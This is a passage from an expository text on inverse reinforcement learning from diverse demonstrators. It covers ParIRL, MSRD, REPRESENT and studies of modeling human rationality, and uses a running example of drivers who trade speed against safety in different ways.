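A user may want to drive less aggressively than Fast but faster than Cautious. Kim, Yoo and Woo (2024), in *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation*, produce a range of policies between those of two experts. Their method, ParIRL, infers a reward and a policy from each expert's recordings, then looks for new rewards between the two it inferred.

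To find a reward between two others, the method first measures the distance between those two, ignoring differences that don't affect which policy is best. The new reward should be close to one of them, and its distances from the two should add up to the distance between them. The machine trains under the new reward until it has a good policy for it. The next round starts from the new policies and moves further towards the middle. Finally, a single network learns to reproduce the whole range of policies, with a setting that lets the user move between styles.

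Practice can uncover actions that neither expert demonstrated, such as the third action in the proof. It also requires a simulator or a safe place to try things out, whereas MA-BC needs only recordings.

Kim and colleagues compared sets of policies by hypervolume. With two criteria, this is the area covered by all the results that at least one policy in the set matches or beats, measured from a fixed reference point. A larger area is better. The comparison method was AIRL, an established method of inverse reinforcement learning, which they trained on the two experts' data merged in various proportions.

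| Environment | Trained on the true rewards | ParIRL | AIRL on merged data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 6.06 | 5.89 | 5.01 |
| Swimmer | 5.60 | 4.96 | 3.83 |
| Cheetah | 5.09 | 5.27 | 4.25 |
| Ant (speed and energy) | 6.30 | 4.99 | 4.08 |
| Ant (two directions) | 6.78 | 5.61 | 4.49 |

ParIRL covered more than AIRL in all five environments, and in the cheetah environment it also covered more than the method that used the true rewards. Changing the proportions of the merged data mostly produced policies close to an average of the experts' actions, which fits the theorem about merging.

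The team also tested the method in a driving simulator, with one expert driving in a "comfort" style and another in a "sport" style. The policies between these styles made zero to two lane changes, and one kept a moderate speed and changed lanes once. The style changed gradually, but the criteria were speed and energy efficiency, so the experiment doesn't show how the method would handle speed and safety.

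### Shared tasks and personal styles

Other methods try to separate what all demonstrators want from what each wants individually. Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, give the example of tennis players who all want to win but play in different styles. Their method, MSRD, describes each demonstrator's reward as

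$$R_i=R_0+\alpha_i\tilde R_i,$$

where $R_0$ is the shared task reward, $\tilde R_i$ is the reward for demonstrator $i$'s style, and $\alpha_i$ is the weight on that style. A separate neural network represents each reward. Training adjusts them until policies that pursue the combined rewards behave like the demonstrators, and a penalty keeps the style rewards small, so whatever the demonstrators have in common tends to end up in $R_0$.

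The team tested this on a pendulum balanced on a moving cart, using 20 artificial styles such as leaning left or right. The learned task reward correlated at 0.998 with the true one, compared with 0.51 for a single reward that AIRL learned from all the styles. On a one-legged robot that could hop or crawl forwards, the correlations were 0.943 for the task reward and 0.89 for AIRL's. They also asked ten people to guide a robot arm through table-tennis strokes. After half an hour of training on each of three strokes, the robot hit 83% of the balls, and with its best stroke, topspin, it returned 90%.

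If the separation is right, we could rank players by $R_0$ alone, for instance by how many balls they return, regardless of whether they prefer slice or topspin. But MSRD assumes that every player is close to the best possible score on the shared task, so there should be little difference in skill to rank. The thesis *Robot Learning from Heterogeneous Demonstration* (Chen, 2020) treats differences in strategy and differences in performance as two problems with separate algorithms, so an engineer who uses them has to know which problem the data has.

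*Better Than Diverse Demonstrators* (Xue, Chen and Gombolay, 2025), a later paper from the same group, introduces REPRESENT, a method that addresses both at once. The method first infers an initial reward and policy from each demonstrator. It then adds increasing amounts of random noise to each policy and records how the score falls, assuming that more noise makes performance worse. This produces examples of better and worse behaviour in each style. Finally, the method fits a shared reward and personal style rewards to the smoothed scores, which lets it extrapolate to behaviour better than the demonstrations.

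In each of three simulated tasks, the task reward learned from two imperfect demonstrators correlated with the true reward at 0.929 to 0.999. On the cheetah robot, the demonstrators scored 1,243 and 1,173, and policies trained on their combined rewards scored 3,930 and 3,861. In another test, people used a simulated arm to move a kettle to a burner, either by pushing the kettle's body or by holding its handle. The score was the negative of the kettle's distance from the burner, summed over the run, so higher scores were better. Demonstrations of one technique scored −123 and those of the other scored −174, while a policy trained on the shared reward scored −106.

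That score ranks the kettle demonstrations without favoring either technique. But if the kettle is full of boiling water, holding the handle may be part of the task. Whether drivers can be ranked also depends on what the task includes. If the task is only to arrive, Fast, Cautious and even Clumsy do it equally well, and Clumsy's near-misses are just a difference in style. The drivers can be ranked again if the task also includes speed and safety, with a fixed trade-off between them.

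The recordings don't determine which part of a demonstrator's reward belongs to the task and which to style, for the same reason that IRLEED couldn't divide a demonstrator's personal weight on a criterion into a shared part and a deviation. In REPRESENT, one training term keeps the style rewards small and another makes them easy to tell apart. Xue and colleagues tuned the balance between these terms by experiment. On the one-legged robot, removing the term that keeps style rewards small raised the score of the shared-reward policy from 1,692 to 1,785 and lowered the scores of the two personal policies, one from 1,316 to 1,090 and the other from 2,893 to 2,269.

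These results also suggest that the "style" rewards contained part of the task. On the true task reward, the policy trained on the shared reward alone scored 1,692, while one that also followed the second demonstrator's style scored 2,893. Ranking demonstrators only by the learned shared reward could therefore miss some of what makes them good.

### Errors kept as preferences, and preferences discarded as errors

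A method that assumes everyone is on the Pareto front has to treat Clumsy's mistakes as something he wanted. MA-BC would learn a policy that reproduces his mistakes, which could also affect the other policies. If he is the only driver recorded on ice, his handling of ice counts as shared data and goes into every policy. If he brakes late where Fast and Cautious brake on time, the situation counts as disputed, and those two can no longer share data about it.

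Methods with personal rewards have a similar weakness. Chen and colleagues suggest that a personal reward might capture a demonstrator's shortcomings as well as their style. On the one-legged robot, MSRD's task reward had a correlation of 0.943 with the true reward in Chen and colleagues' own test, but only 0.551 when Xue and colleagues used imperfect demonstrators. The two tests also differed in other ways.

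The opposite error is to treat an unusual preference as incompetence. *Good in Bad (GiB)* (2026) divides demonstrations into subtasks and labels each one good or bad by how consistent it is with the others. The paper acknowledges that variation between ordinary users can reflect valid differences in strategy as well as poor performance. A sound technique that few people use may be labeled "bad" because it is far from the average. ILEED can make the same mistake with Cautious when most of the recorded decisions are Fast's.

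Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, compare overestimating people's abilities with underestimating them. A person uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry coffee, and even at their best spills three-quarters of it. A robot that assumes the person could have made any movement concludes that they wanted to spill the coffee. A robot that assumes they could have done little else leaves open whether they wanted it upright or spilled. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that, in the worst case, a robot that overestimates people's abilities learns the wrong reward, while one that underestimates them learns nothing.

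Their own method compares each demonstration only with similar or simpler movements, such as the same one with less frequent corrections. Even if the person spills, their demonstration then compares well with the alternatives, so the robot infers that upright is better. In a study with ten students and three tasks, this method estimated the intended reward more accurately than one that assumed people could make any movement.

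Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found a similar asymmetry for the precision $\beta$, the measure of reliability that IRLEED also uses. Take a driver whose price is 3 and who can drive only like Fast, at a cost of 32, or like Cautious, at 29. On a bad day she drives like Fast. The standard model gives this mistake a probability of

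$$\frac{1}{1+e^{3\beta}},$$

which is 43% if $\beta$ is 0.1 and 5% if it is 1. A machine that uses the higher value will therefore take one bad day as strong evidence that her price is lower. If she never made mistakes, a low $\beta$ would still leave her true price among the best explanations, and the machine would only be less certain of it.

Ghosal and colleagues recommend measuring $\beta$ by giving people a known goal and seeing how well they pursue it. In a study with seven people and deliberately slippery controls, this improved what the machine learned from demonstrations. It made little difference to what the machine learned from comparisons between two finished routes, which people made almost perfectly. A driver who demonstrates badly may therefore still be able to say which of two recorded drives she prefers.

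Underestimating people also causes problems, because a robot that treats their short-sighted behaviour as random noise loses the information in it. *Human irrationality*, a 2021 paper, argues that such behaviour can carry more information about a person's reward than rational behaviour does, if the robot models the short-sightedness correctly.

It would be wrong to conclude from these results that discarding Cautious is the safer error. Underestimating someone is fairly safe while the machine stays unsure what they want. A method that discards Cautious and copies Fast isn't unsure at all, because it has adopted Fast's trade-off for everybody. The costs of the two errors depend on the user's price. In minutes per trip, compared with the best of the four drivers, they are:

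| User's price | Receiving Clumsy's policy | Receiving Fast's because Cautious was discarded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0 |
| 3 | 13 | 3 |
| 6 | 25 | 12 |

Copying Clumsy is worse at every price, but keeping his policy on a list doesn't harm a user unless they end up with it. For a user with a price of 3, keeping Clumsy's policy does more harm than discarding Cautious only if the chance of receiving it exceeds 3 in 13 (about 23%). At a price of 6, the chance must exceed 48%.

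Mistaking errors for preferences therefore does more harm when nobody checks the policies afterwards, as with a household robot that copies its only teacher, and in dangerous tasks where one bad policy can do great damage. Discarding preferences does more harm when users differ widely, when someone will compare the policies before using them, or when the engineer deletes the discarded recordings, since a poor policy is easy to remove later and a lost one is hard to recover.

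An engineer with enough measurements of the criteria can avoid much of this choice by removing only the demonstrators whom others dominate. This removes Clumsy and keeps both Fast and Cautious. The choice is harder to avoid when nobody has measured the relevant criteria, as when a robot's data include how its arm moved but not how much coffee was in the cup.

### What the user still has to choose

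Someone has to pick one policy from the set before the car can drive. ParIRL's setting makes this easy, but it specifies a position between two experts, and choosing the halfway point doesn't determine how many minutes a near-miss counts for. The engineer should therefore run each policy many times and show users the results: 20 minutes and 4 near-misses, 22 minutes and 2, or 26 minutes and 1.

Users can also switch policies between trips, taking the fast one to the station and the cautious one home with a sleeping baby. Someone still has to remove the policies that are too dangerous for cyclists before users choose. Many users will never change the setting, so whoever chooses the default will choose the trade-off for them.
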